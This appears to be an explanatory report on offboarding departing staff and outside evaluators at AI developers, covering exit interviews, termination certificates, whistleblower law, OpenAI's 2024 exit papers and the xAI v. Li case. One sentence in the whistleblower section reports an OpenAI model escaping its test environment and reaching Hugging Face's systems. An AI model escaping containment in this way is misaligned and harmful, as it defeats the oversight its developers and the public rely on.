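A written list of valuable secrets would be useful to a competitor, so the reminder should name topics and leave out technical details. For the most sensitive projects, the interviewer can show the departing employee the list and keep the only copy, though she will then have to rely on her memory or the legal contact. The manager also should not list everything the team ever did, because that would be no more useful than the generic reminder.

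### Would an interview have caught Anthony Levandowski?

Levandowski was a manager at Waymo, Google's self-driving car business. According to IPWatchdog, he downloaded 14,000 confidential documents, resigned over a month later, in late January 2016, and started a self-driving truck company that Uber bought that year. Waymo said it had no evidence that Uber was using its technology until December 2016, when a supplier mistakenly emailed it a circuit diagram. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, and Uber settled for $245 million in stock. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received a presidential pardon.

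IPWatchdog argues that Waymo could have prevented its dispute with Uber if it had known about the files Anthony Levandowski had taken and his plans when he resigned, and that questioning him was an obvious way to find out. The article does not establish whether anyone interviewed him. By its account, he had already arranged his deal with Uber, so he had strong reason to lie.

People are poor at spotting lies, although the article suggests that body language can give a leaver away. In a 2006 review of experiments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people recognised 47% of lies and wrongly doubted 39% of true statements. Suppose five of 200 leavers have taken files and deny it. At those rates, an interviewer who judged by manner alone would suspect about two of the five and 76 of the 195 honest leavers.

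The download logs were a much better source. IPWatchdog recommends a forensic examination when a departing employee's answers seem odd, such as a senior engineer claiming to be opening an ice cream shop. But security can check the logs of everyone who had access to valuable material without waiting for an odd answer, and a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing 14,000 downloaded documents. Waymo still might not have stopped the sale, since Uber knew about the files when it agreed to buy the company, according to IPWatchdog, but Waymo could have gone to court almost a year earlier.

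The exit interview can help explain what the logs show. Before mentioning any upload, the interviewer can ask whether the leaver has copied company files to a private account in the past three months. An honest leaver who has done so will often say yes and help get the files back. If a leaver denies it but the logs show 2,000 files were copied, the company has a good reason to make a forensic image of her laptop. The denial and the logs still don't prove theft, because people forget what their devices copy automatically.

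### What a leaver can decline

In the United States, no general law requires an employee to tell her employer where she is going next, though her contract may. The company can require her to attend an exit interview during paid hours while she still works there, but can only ask her to attend one after her last day.

| The leaver declines to | What the employer can do | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
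| Attend | Send the reminder and the questions in writing | Treating her absence as evidence of theft |
| Name the next employer | Set her access by what she can reach, and review the logs | Holding back final pay until she answers |
| Sign an acknowledgment of existing duties | Record when and how it gave her the reminder | Telling her that the duties depend on her signature |
| Make new promises | Offer extra money for them | Threatening pay or equity that she has already earned |

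The confidentiality agreement a departing employee signed on her first day usually still binds her if she refuses what the company asks at the exit interview, so her refusal does the company little harm. But Sullivan & Cromwell point out that if the employer wants to add a new restriction, it has to give her something in return and keep the restriction narrow enough to comply with state and federal law.

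An IPWatchdog article advises companies to report any refusal to sign to the relevant managers, and to look more closely at anyone who won't discuss their plans. Checking the logs more closely is reasonable, but a refusal to sign is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A cautious lawyer may tell any client to sign nothing, and Apple alleges that some of its departing employees received such advice. The article also mentions sending formal letters to the departing employee and the new employer. The letter to the new employer should describe the employee's continuing duties and make no accusation that the company can't support.

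### What exit papers may not forbid

Several laws protect people who report wrongdoing or talk about their work. They cover different people and audiences, so an exit agreement can comply with one and break another.

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The law also allows disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must include notice of this immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that covers confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that leaves the notice out can still sue, but it can't recover exemplary damages (an extra sum on top of the loss) or legal fees from that person. The notice therefore belongs in the exit agreement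 as well as the hiring contract. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or warnings about a danger that breaks no law.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to SEC staff. Under Rule 21F-17, even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can count as impeding (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The SEC has brought cases over separation agreements since 2015, according to *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*.

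The SEC's whistleblower rule matters to privately held AI developers. Bishop notes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the rule's words "no person" could apply to anyone. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. A developer that misleads investors about the safety of its models might break securities law, and an employee who knows about it can go to the SEC regardless of what she has signed.

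The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, including by talking to each other or to the press. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the federal labour board ruled that an employer broke the law just by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. An appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning, and the board often changes its position when its members change. The Act excludes supervisors, which may rule out researchers who lead teams. It also may not protect someone who warns that a model endangers the public, because that is not clearly a complaint about working conditions.

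Since 2024, California law has barred employers from including a non-compete in an employment contract or trying to enforce one. Under Government Code section 12964.5, a separation agreement can't stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and any non-disparagement clause must include a statement to that effect. The employer must tell the departing employee that she can consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. The rules on separation agreements don't apply to a negotiated settlement of a claim the employee has already filed.

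California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most computing-intensive AI models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk. Those employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

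The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on other laws. It doesn't clearly protect someone who first reports a concern after leaving, and it doesn't cover statements to the public. The risk must also meet a threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

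The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would lower the threshold for protecting whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. An employee who had warned the government of that risk beforehand might have had no protection.

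In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The whistleblower protections still appear to be only a proposal, so a developer can't yet cite them as law in its exit papers.

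### OpenAI's 2024 exit papers

OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee a letter with an ordinary reminder to return the key card and laptop. The letter also made a much broader demand that anyone with vested equity, meaning company units they had already earned, sign a release within 60 days to keep it.

The release ran to 20 paragraphs. The leaver had to:

- give up legal claims against the company, including whistleblowing claims, as far as the law allowed
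- give up any money that a government agency might recover for them
- keep the terms of the release secret forever, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family
- make no disparaging statement "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation"
- return all company documents and keep proprietary information confidential.

If the leaver broke these terms, OpenAI could take back the equity. The release did allow people to give information to government agencies and to exercise labour rights that they could not legally waive. It also attached the confidentiality agreement they had signed at the start of the job, which is good practice.

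Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement and put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported in Vox that May that the agreement banned criticism of the company for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Vox also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign.

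OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on May 18 and said he had not known about the practice. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents putting leavers' equity at risk bore the signatures of Altman and other executives, though he could have signed without reading the clause. In an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then at Anthropic, accused Altman of having lied to staff about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

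On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove the non-disparagement language from those papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also controlled who could take part in its organised share sales, the main way for staff to turn equity into cash. In June, CNBC reported that the company would let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones.

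The dispute continued after the reversal. On July 1, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The following month, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of OpenAI's agreements and whether the company had removed the restrictive terms from all of them. No later version of the exit papers seems to be public, so outsiders can't check the wording. SB 53 has since made some contractual limits on reporting unlawful in California, but a promise not to criticise the company in public can still be legal there.

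### How broad papers silence people

The release's definition of proprietary information included OpenAI's "policies", "practices" and "staffing". A former safety tester who said publicly that the company had cut its tests short could have broken the confidentiality clause, the non-disparagement clause, or both. She might have won in court, but someone with $2 million in equity and a 5% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000, and most people would keep quiet.

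The secrecy clause made this silence hard to notice, because a former employee could not explain why she wasn't talking. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer titled an article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had little more to reveal or were afraid to say more.

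Exit papers that demand too much also harm the company's legitimate interests. A researcher who has heard about them may suspect a trap when the company makes a fair request, such as asking her to confirm that she has returned her files. OpenAI put the promise to return documents in the same release as the non-disparagement clause, so anyone who refused to sign because of that clause also made no new promise to return documents.

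A developer can use separate documents for existing duties, returned material and new promises. The reminder of existing duties needs no signature. The certificate about returned material should contain only facts that the departing employee can check. If the company wants new promises, it can put them in an optional agreement, pay for them with money that the employee hasn't already earned, and give her time to show the agreement to a lawyer.

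## Certificates that everything was returned and deleted

A termination certificate is a signed statement covering some of what a company asks at the exit interview. Part of xAI's certificate became public in August 2025, when the company sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had signed it four weeks earlier.

### What xAI's certificate adds to the hiring agreement

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) quotes from both the certificate and the confidentiality agreement that Li signed on his first day. The two documents overlap heavily.

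| What the leaver signs on the last day | What the hiring agreement already had | What the certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| She has complied with all the agreement's terms | The terms | A statement of fact, which can be false |
| She has made a "diligent search" for company documents, property and information | Nothing that xAI quotes | A new claim about effort |
| She has returned all company documents, including code, plans and customer lists | A duty to return them | A statement that she has done so |
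| If she used a personal system for company information, she will give the company a usable copy and then permanently delete it | The same duty | Very little |
| She will give access to her system, "as reasonably requested", so that the company can verify this | The same promise | Very little |
| She will keep confidential information secret | The same promise | A reminder |

A certificate signed on an employee's last day usefully adds a statement that she has returned everything, which she could only promise to do on her first day. If she knows the statement is false, the company can sue her for fraud as well as breach of contract, and xAI sued Li for both.

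In the deletion clause xAI quotes, the leaver agrees to hand over a copy and then delete the original, rather than confirming that she has already done so. That is the right order, but the quoted text sets no date for either step. Someone with 2,000 files in her iCloud account could sign the clause honestly and then forget to do either. She could not honestly sign the clause above it, which states that she has already returned everything, but someone signing a stack of exit papers may not notice the difference.

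The access clause is hard to use in California, where a routine request to look inside private accounts may break the law. A company has a stronger legal position once it has a specific reason for suspicion, which usually has to come from its own logs.

None of the quoted clauses requires departing staff to list the personal devices and accounts that have held company material. This omission matters most when someone has copied files and then deleted the copies. Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, left xAI for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's answer to a separate lawsuit (OpenAI, 2025), xAI alleges that he moved source code to a personal laptop and deleted it while he still worked at xAI. A person in that position might truthfully certify that he had nothing left to return, and the company would never learn about the copy.

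### xAI v. Xuechen Li

The following account comes from xAI's complaint, and no court has ruled on whether all of it is true.

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok, the company's AI model, and had access to every part of its technology. In the summer of 2025 xAI arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares, and he received the last of the money on July 25. That day he renamed and compressed confidential files on his work laptop, then copied them to personal storage. He also deleted his browser history and system logs.

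He resigned on July 28 to join OpenAI, where he was due to start on August 19. xAI alleges that he had accepted the job before he resigned. In OpenAI's account, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden summarises it in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, OpenAI made the offer on July 28 and he accepted by August 1. He signed the certificate on August 1, his last day at xAI.

On August 11, xAI found the copying during a routine review of logs from its data-protection software. The same day, it emailed Li a demand letter asking him to return and delete the files, describe in writing what he had taken, and give access to the storage he had used. He hired a criminal defence lawyer, who came with him to meetings at the offices of xAI's law firm on August 14 and 15. xAI says he admitted there, aloud and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. For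 part of the following weekend, he let the company hold two of his laptops and his phone, but not open them.

On August 18 he signed a second document, which authorised an outside examiner to copy and search his devices and accounts. Its scope was broad and included anything he had about AI in general. He stated that he was supplying the passwords needed for full access and agreed not to change them until at least September 15.

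xAI then found that the password for the most important account, the one that had received the files, was missing. Li had changed it on August 11, after the demand letter arrived. The examination of his devices also revealed accounts he had not listed, some of them with xAI material in them. His lawyer replied that he did not remember the password or the other accounts. xAI sued on August 28.

### Li's response and where the case stands

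Li has said little in public about what happened, with good reason. According to his court filings, as Beck Reed Riden describes them, the FBI searched him and his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Agents took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

At a hearing on September 2, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary order but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Judge Rita Lin issued the order that day. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which kept its draft title, Li had to surrender his devices and accounts for examination and stay out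 of generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. He also had to list every place where xAI's confidential information was or had ever been, which the quoted parts of the certificate don't cover. The order allowed him to object under the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to testify against oneself.

Li objected, arguing that naming devices and accounts would give prosecutors the link they needed. On September 9 the judge ruled that he had to attend questioning under oath but could refuse to answer individual questions. OpenAI withdrew its job offer and says he never worked there, sent it any code or mentioned having any.

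The judge based her temporary order on a preliminary view of the evidence. No criminal charge or final ruling on xAI's claims against Li appears to be public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported that the same judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI on June 15, 2026, and barred xAI from filing it again. That ruling did not decide whether Li took anything.

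### Did the certificate protect xAI?

The copying was already a week old when Li signed the certificate, so the certificate could not have stopped it. It might still have led xAI to find the copying sooner, but xAI alleges that it had the opposite effect. The company says it trusted the certificate, let Li leave "without any further investigation" and did not treat him as a threat. To win on fraud, xAI has to show that it relied on the false statement, so its lawyers had a reason to put this strongly.

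If the pleading is accurate, the certificate made xAI less safe, because the company skipped a check it would otherwise have made. If xAI instead had no practice of checking the logs before an engineer left, the certificate made no difference to security. The complaint describes the August 11 review as routine, which fits the second possibility a little better. It also states that xAI uses Revision 3 of NIST's SP 800-171 as its baseline, and the departure requirement in that document doesn't include a review of the leaver's logs.

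If xAI had checked on July 28, it would have found the copying three days after it happened, while he was still an employee and would be until that Friday. The company could have cut his access, called him to a meeting during paid hours and examined his laptop before he had any warning. By August 11, when xAI was writing to him, he had left the company, and he allegedly changed the password that day.

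The August 18 authorisation failed in much the same way. xAI held off suing because Li had signed it and seemed to be cooperating, but later found that a password was missing. Someone could have tested each login, with Li and his lawyer present, before xAI accepted the signature.

Google had a similar experience with Linwei Ding, the engineer later convicted of stealing its files. According to the indictment, Google noticed an upload to a private account in early December 2023 and asked him about it. He signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted any company information he found. He did not mention that he had uploaded more than 1,000 other files earlier, and he resigned 18 days later.

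### What it is worth in court

The certificate is more useful as evidence than as protection. It shows that Li was shown his duties in writing a week after the alleged copying, which makes it hard to argue that he did not know about them. In US trade secret cases, a company can win extra damages if the theft was wilful and malicious, so proof of what someone knew can add a lot to the award.

The certificate's value as evidence of intent depends on what other evidence the company has. Against Li, the alleged deletion of logs and the handwritten admission would be much stronger evidence than a form that every departing employee signs. The certificate might matter more in a case with no confession, but an employee whose laptop had synced files without her noticing would also sign a false one. A false answer to a specific question, such as whether she has ever stored company code in a private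 cloud account, is much harder to explain as a mistake.

xAI has also had to explain why it believed Li. Courts look for reasonable protective measures in trade secret cases, and a defendant can ask whether accepting a signature in place of a log check was one. A court might well answer yes, since xAI had access limits, training and monitoring software too. But the argument that helps with the fraud claim is awkward for the trade secret claim.

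The certificate did not help xAI's case against OpenAI, the company Li was going to join, because Li's promises to xAI could show what he knew but not what his interviewers knew. xAI alleged that during recruitment Li gave OpenAI's engineers a presentation on his work, and that his slides, marked "confidential material" on the first page, contained details of how xAI trained Grok 4. It did not allege that he showed them the slides. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, Judge Lin found too little to suggest that the engineers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets.

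Apart from the general promise of secrecy, the clauses xAI quotes from the form deal mainly with documents and systems, which leaves a gap for disclosures like the alleged presentation. A developer could add a question about whether the leaver has given another company any technical talk about her work, including in a job interview.

An employer can make even an honest certificate untrue. In defending itself against xAI, OpenAI alleged that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps on their own phones for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to people who had left and had tried to leave the chats. If that is right, a departing employee could have truthfully certified that she had no company material and then received some. IT should remove departing staff from group chats before they sign the certificate.

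### Experiments on signed promises

A signature might still prevent some dishonesty by making people think about honesty before they act. Psychologists have tested this idea, with mixed results.

The best-known finding came from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues, who reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles and were paid according to the scores they reported. Of those who signed at the top, 37% claimed more than they had earned, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also reported that drivers who signed an insurance form at the top declared about 10% more miles. Government agencies began to redesign their forms.

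In 2020, Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including all five people who wrote the original paper, published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran five experiments on the same idea with 4,559 people in total, then repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235, about twelve times the original number. Signing first had no detectable effect in any of them. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data.

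An employer therefore shouldn't expect moving the signature line to help. The result is less informative about whether a signed promise is better than none, because the main comparison was between two places to sign.

Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested that more directly in a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They recruited 21,506 people online in the UK and the US to play a game in which they earned money and then declared it for tax. Players could keep more by declaring less. Some played without an oath, and the rest first took one of 21 honesty oaths that the researchers had selected from experts' proposals. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and experts were poor at predicting which would work best.

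These effects are respectable for a few sentences of text, but the players took the oath before they could cheat, whereas a departing employee signs a termination certificate after any copying has happened. If she has taken files, an honest answer means confessing to her employer, perhaps to a crime. She has also mostly decided what to do by then. The players could gain only small sums by lying, while a stolen training recipe could be worth millions to the right buyer. Li had also promised on his first day to return everything and to sign a certificate on leaving if xAI asked for one, but if the allegations are true, he took files anyway.

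A certificate could still deter people whom an oath in an online game would not, because a false certificate has legal consequences, unlike a broken oath in a game. No experiment seems to have tested this on departing employees.

The results probably apply best to people who mean no harm but don't bother to search their old accounts. Suppose 36 of 200 leavers would sign without searching. If the best oath worked as well on them as it did in the tax game, it would lower that share by 8.5 percentage points, which means 17 of the 36 would search after all. To have any chance of that effect, the company should ask for the promise before the search. It could send the form a week before the last day, with a line at the top where the leaver agrees to check each place on the list. The five who took files on purpose would very likely sign whatever the company gave them.

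### Checking before countersigning

A company should compare the certificate with its own records before it accepts it. The leaver fills in a draft a few days before she goes, security compares the draft with the logs, and someone asks her about any differences. Both sides sign only after that. The leaver's part could read:

> Company material has been on these personal devices and accounts, including any I have since emptied: ____. On ____, I gave the company a copy of what I found. On ____, I deleted the items the company listed. I have not been able to check ____.

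The last blank allows an honest person to admit a gap. Without it, she has to choose between overstating her search and refusing to sign. The company's part should record what it did:

> We reviewed uploads, downloads and use of external drives from ____ to ____ and asked about these transfers: ____. We do not give up any claim over material not listed here.

Without that final sentence, a leaver who had hidden something could argue that the company had accepted her account. For an honest leaver, the countersigned copy is a receipt that may help if the company accuses her of something a year later.

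The dates in the company's part matter because a review that began on the day Li resigned would have missed copying from three days earlier. A ninety-day review would have covered Li's copying but not Ding's main uploads, which ended seven months before he resigned. For people who had access to weights or unreleased training code, security should go back as far as the logs do. A leaver may delete the logs on her own laptop, as Li allegedly did, so the company should rely mainly on records that its software sends to a server where the leaver can't alter them.

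The workload is manageable. If reviews take half an hour for each of 150 ordinary leavers a year and three hours for each of the 50 with more sensitive access, the total is 225 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. Leavers with more sensitive access should be reviewed first, because a reviewer who has to treat all 200 alike will soon start skimming.

When someone leaves without notice, security can't finish a proper review in an afternoon. The company can take the leaver's signed statement that day and leave its own part of the certificate blank until the review is done. It should tell her that the review is still under way and give her a date by which it will write to her.

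## Researchers with outside collaborators

Many researchers at AI developers share work with outsiders, because the developers publish research, release code and let outsiders test their models. When one of these researchers leaves, the employer has to deal with the shared work and the outsiders' access as well as the researcher's own access. For example, a researcher can truthfully certify that she has returned all company material and still have editing rights to a draft paper owned by a professor elsewhere.

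### Who the outsiders are

| Outsider | What they share with the researcher | What her exit can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| University co-author | A draft, a chat channel, a results folder, often on university accounts | Company results in a folder that the company can't open |
| Colleague at a university where she also holds a post | Nearly everything, through two sets of accounts | Access through her university account |
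| Visiting student | A guest account and some time on the cluster | An account that nobody is responsible for |
| Open-source maintainer | A public code repository | Release rights that only the leaver had |
| Contractor | Data and instructions, often on the contractor's systems | Files the contractor forgot about |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools and conversations with staff | Notes about unreleased models |

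An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but tests a developer's models or safety practices from inside the company.

### Why ordinary offboarding misses them

A departing researcher may have sponsored guest accounts for two students, meaning that she vouched for them and told IT how long they needed access. HR's alert about her departure doesn't mention the students. If nobody replaces her as sponsor, the accounts may stay open for months because no one knows whether the students still use them. A stricter system closes the accounts when she leaves, but the students may then lose their results a week before a deadline.

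IT can transfer only what the company controls. It can't transfer a manuscript in a professor's account on an online editor, and it may not know that the manuscript exists. If the departing researcher's company account owns the manuscript and IT deletes that account, her co-authors may lose their draft.

A researcher with a joint appointment may keep access to company files through her university account after she leaves. For example, a colleague may have shared a company folder with her university address because that was the account open in her browser. Disabling her company account does not remove that access, and she still uses the university account every day.

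Closing outside collaborators' accounts does not recover files they have already copied. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

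A report for the British defence think tank RUSI lists seven categories of security risk. One is "access persistence", in which someone exploits residual access held by an outsider. The report associates this risk with credentials, outside connections and computing infrastructure, not with sending questions to a model. The evidence that it happens at AI developers is thin. The report's one example is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone, with guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's models. The setting was careless, but nobody has shown that anyone misused the folder. The case does illustrate the ownership problem, because the folder belonged to the contractor.

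### A procedure for each project

The manager and the leaver should go through her outside projects one at a time, starting when she gives notice:

1. **List the shared spaces and their owners.** The list should cover drafts, code, chat channels, storage, conference submission accounts, and any university systems where company staff are the guests.
2. **Decide what happens to the work.** The company can transfer it to a colleague, let the leaver continue under a written agreement, or freeze it.
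3. **Settle authorship, affiliation and publication review**, the company's check for confidential material before a paper goes out.
4. **End each outsider's access or find a new sponsor.** Either way, the account gets an end date.
5. **Record what the leaver may keep using**, and give her a copy.

A transfer suits work that the company wants to finish itself. If the departing researcher will continue the research at a university, a written agreement should state which data each side may use, who reviews drafts and how quickly. Freezing makes sense when the work depends on confidential material or the two sides are in dispute, but the company should set a date for a final decision. Otherwise, a freeze easily becomes permanent because nobody still at the company cares about the paper.

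Authorship depends on who contributed, so a resignation is no reason for the company to drop the departing researcher's name, or for her to drop a colleague who stays. Authors commonly list the employer where they did the work as their affiliation and add their new employer as their present address.

A new sponsor should know the project. Someone who has never met the student will probably approve every renewal request that arrives.

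None of this works well when someone leaves abruptly, because the company can no longer ask them much. A developer can prepare by keeping a register of outside projects, adding each one on the day it starts and listing its shared spaces, the outside collaborators' names and a second sponsor.

### A researcher leaves for a university

Suppose a researcher is leaving to become a professor. She and two doctoral students have co-written a paper on a way to filter training data, which is under review at a conference. She also has a public code repository and a folder of unpublished results.

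| Item | Status | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the public repository | Public | She can use it under its licence, like anyone else. A colleague takes over the company's copy |
| The submitted paper | Cleared for release | The authors can publish that version |
| Further tests on public models | Confidential until cleared | The company reviews them before her last day |
| Tests on an unreleased company model | Confidential | They stay with the company, and the students delete any copies |
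| The filter settings used in the company's own training | Confidential | They stay with the company |

The public code needs the least work. The company can remove her right to approve changes to its repository, but it can't withdraw the permission to use the code that a typical open-source licence has already given everyone. If only she can publish new versions, she should hand over that right before IT closes her accounts. The company may want her to stay on as an outside maintainer, with an employee approving her changes.

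The paper is harder to handle because it will probably change. Four days after she leaves, the conference's reviewers ask whether the method works on larger models and want an answer within a week. She knows it does from the tests on the unreleased model. She can't quote those results, and even a confident "yes" would disclose what they showed. The students could run a new test on a large public model, or the company could clear a single figure for release. Both options depend on someone at the company replying within a day or two, so the company should name that person before she leaves.

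She should also switch her conference account to a personal email address. If it still uses her company address, reviewers' questions will go to a mailbox she can't open.

A colleague takes over as the students' sponsor until the final version is due, and IT limits the students' accounts to the project folder. One student had planned to use the unpublished results in her thesis. Universities generally make theses public, so she needs to know which results she can include before she spends six months writing about them.

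The record for the leaver could read:

> You may use the public code under its licence, the submitted paper, and the results on the attached list. Our filter settings and the tests on unreleased models remain confidential. For changes to the paper, write to ____, who will answer within two working days.

If her university group finds good filter settings within a few months, the company may still suspect that she remembered them. US trade secret law allows independent discovery, but someone who once knew the secret will find it hard to prove. Dated records of the group's experiments, including the settings that failed, would be her best evidence.

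### How embedded evaluators leave

Some outsiders now have nearly as much access as staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six researchers use Anthropic's laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

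OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The access still matters at offboarding because, according to OpenAI's description, it can include model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

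When evaluators leave, much of the work is the same as for an employee. Company laptops and on-site work make it easier, because fewer files should reach the evaluators' own systems.

Knowing when to start offboarding is harder. An evaluator's access should end when the assessment ends, when she moves to another project, or when she leaves her own employer, but as with contractors, the developer may not hear of any of these. The end date can also move. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating a security incident and spent six.

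Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so it should end in mid-January, and the two organisations intend to begin a larger assessment early in 2027. OpenAI should close the accounts in between and issue new ones, even though leaving them open would be convenient, because the next assessment may need different people and access.

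The published terms only partly cover exits. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which restrict where an evaluator can work next. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists terms on access, payment, staff selection, disputes and publication, and mentions that OpenAI supplies the devices. It doesn't cover returning those devices, deleting notes or closing accounts, though the signed agreement may.

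Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would fill this gap: rules for revoking access, limits on copies taken off-site, and a decision in advance on whether evaluators keep their notes, delete them or place them in escrow with a third party. The rule for notes is the hardest to settle. An evaluator may need them a year later to defend a finding, and a developer that can order their deletion can destroy the evidence behind a critical report. But notes kept on an evaluator's own systems are a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Escrow seems the best compromise, provided the agreement either requires both sides' consent to open the notes or names an arbitrator.

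Evaluators' memories may be more valuable than their notes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with the stated aim of removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's evaluators still know what was redacted, and METR also works inside OpenAI. A developer could reasonably ask METR to keep separate teams for the two companies, at least for the most sensitive work.

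Cooling-off periods apply when an evaluator wants to join a developer. Charnock and colleagues point to similar rules for bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and auditors. They think the periods also give evaluators less reason to go easy on a company, since they can't take a job there soon. But they warn that the periods could make evaluators harder to recruit in a field with few qualified people. California's law against non-competes might also make an evaluator's promise to wait hard to enforce. OpenAI can decline to hire its own assessors for a year, but it can't stop a rival from hiring them.

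An evaluator's exit papers also need to protect her right to report wrongdoing. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of a developer, so it may not cover METR's staff at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the agreement preserve any whistleblowing rights that apply.

### What caution costs open science

When a company freezes a paper, a doctoral student can lose a job over it, and other researchers may waste months repeating an experiment that the company already knows will fail. The company also loses potential hires, because many researchers choose employers that let them publish. Still, it has reason to be cautious, because no one can take a paper back once it is out.

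Publication reviewers have an incentive to say no. They may be blamed for letting a secret out, but they will probably never hear again about a former colleague's harmless paper that they blocked. Setting a deadline, requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would make refusal less comfortable.

Under its agreement with the evaluator Apollo, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A developer could also give departing researchers these terms, which would matter most for papers about the risks of its own models.

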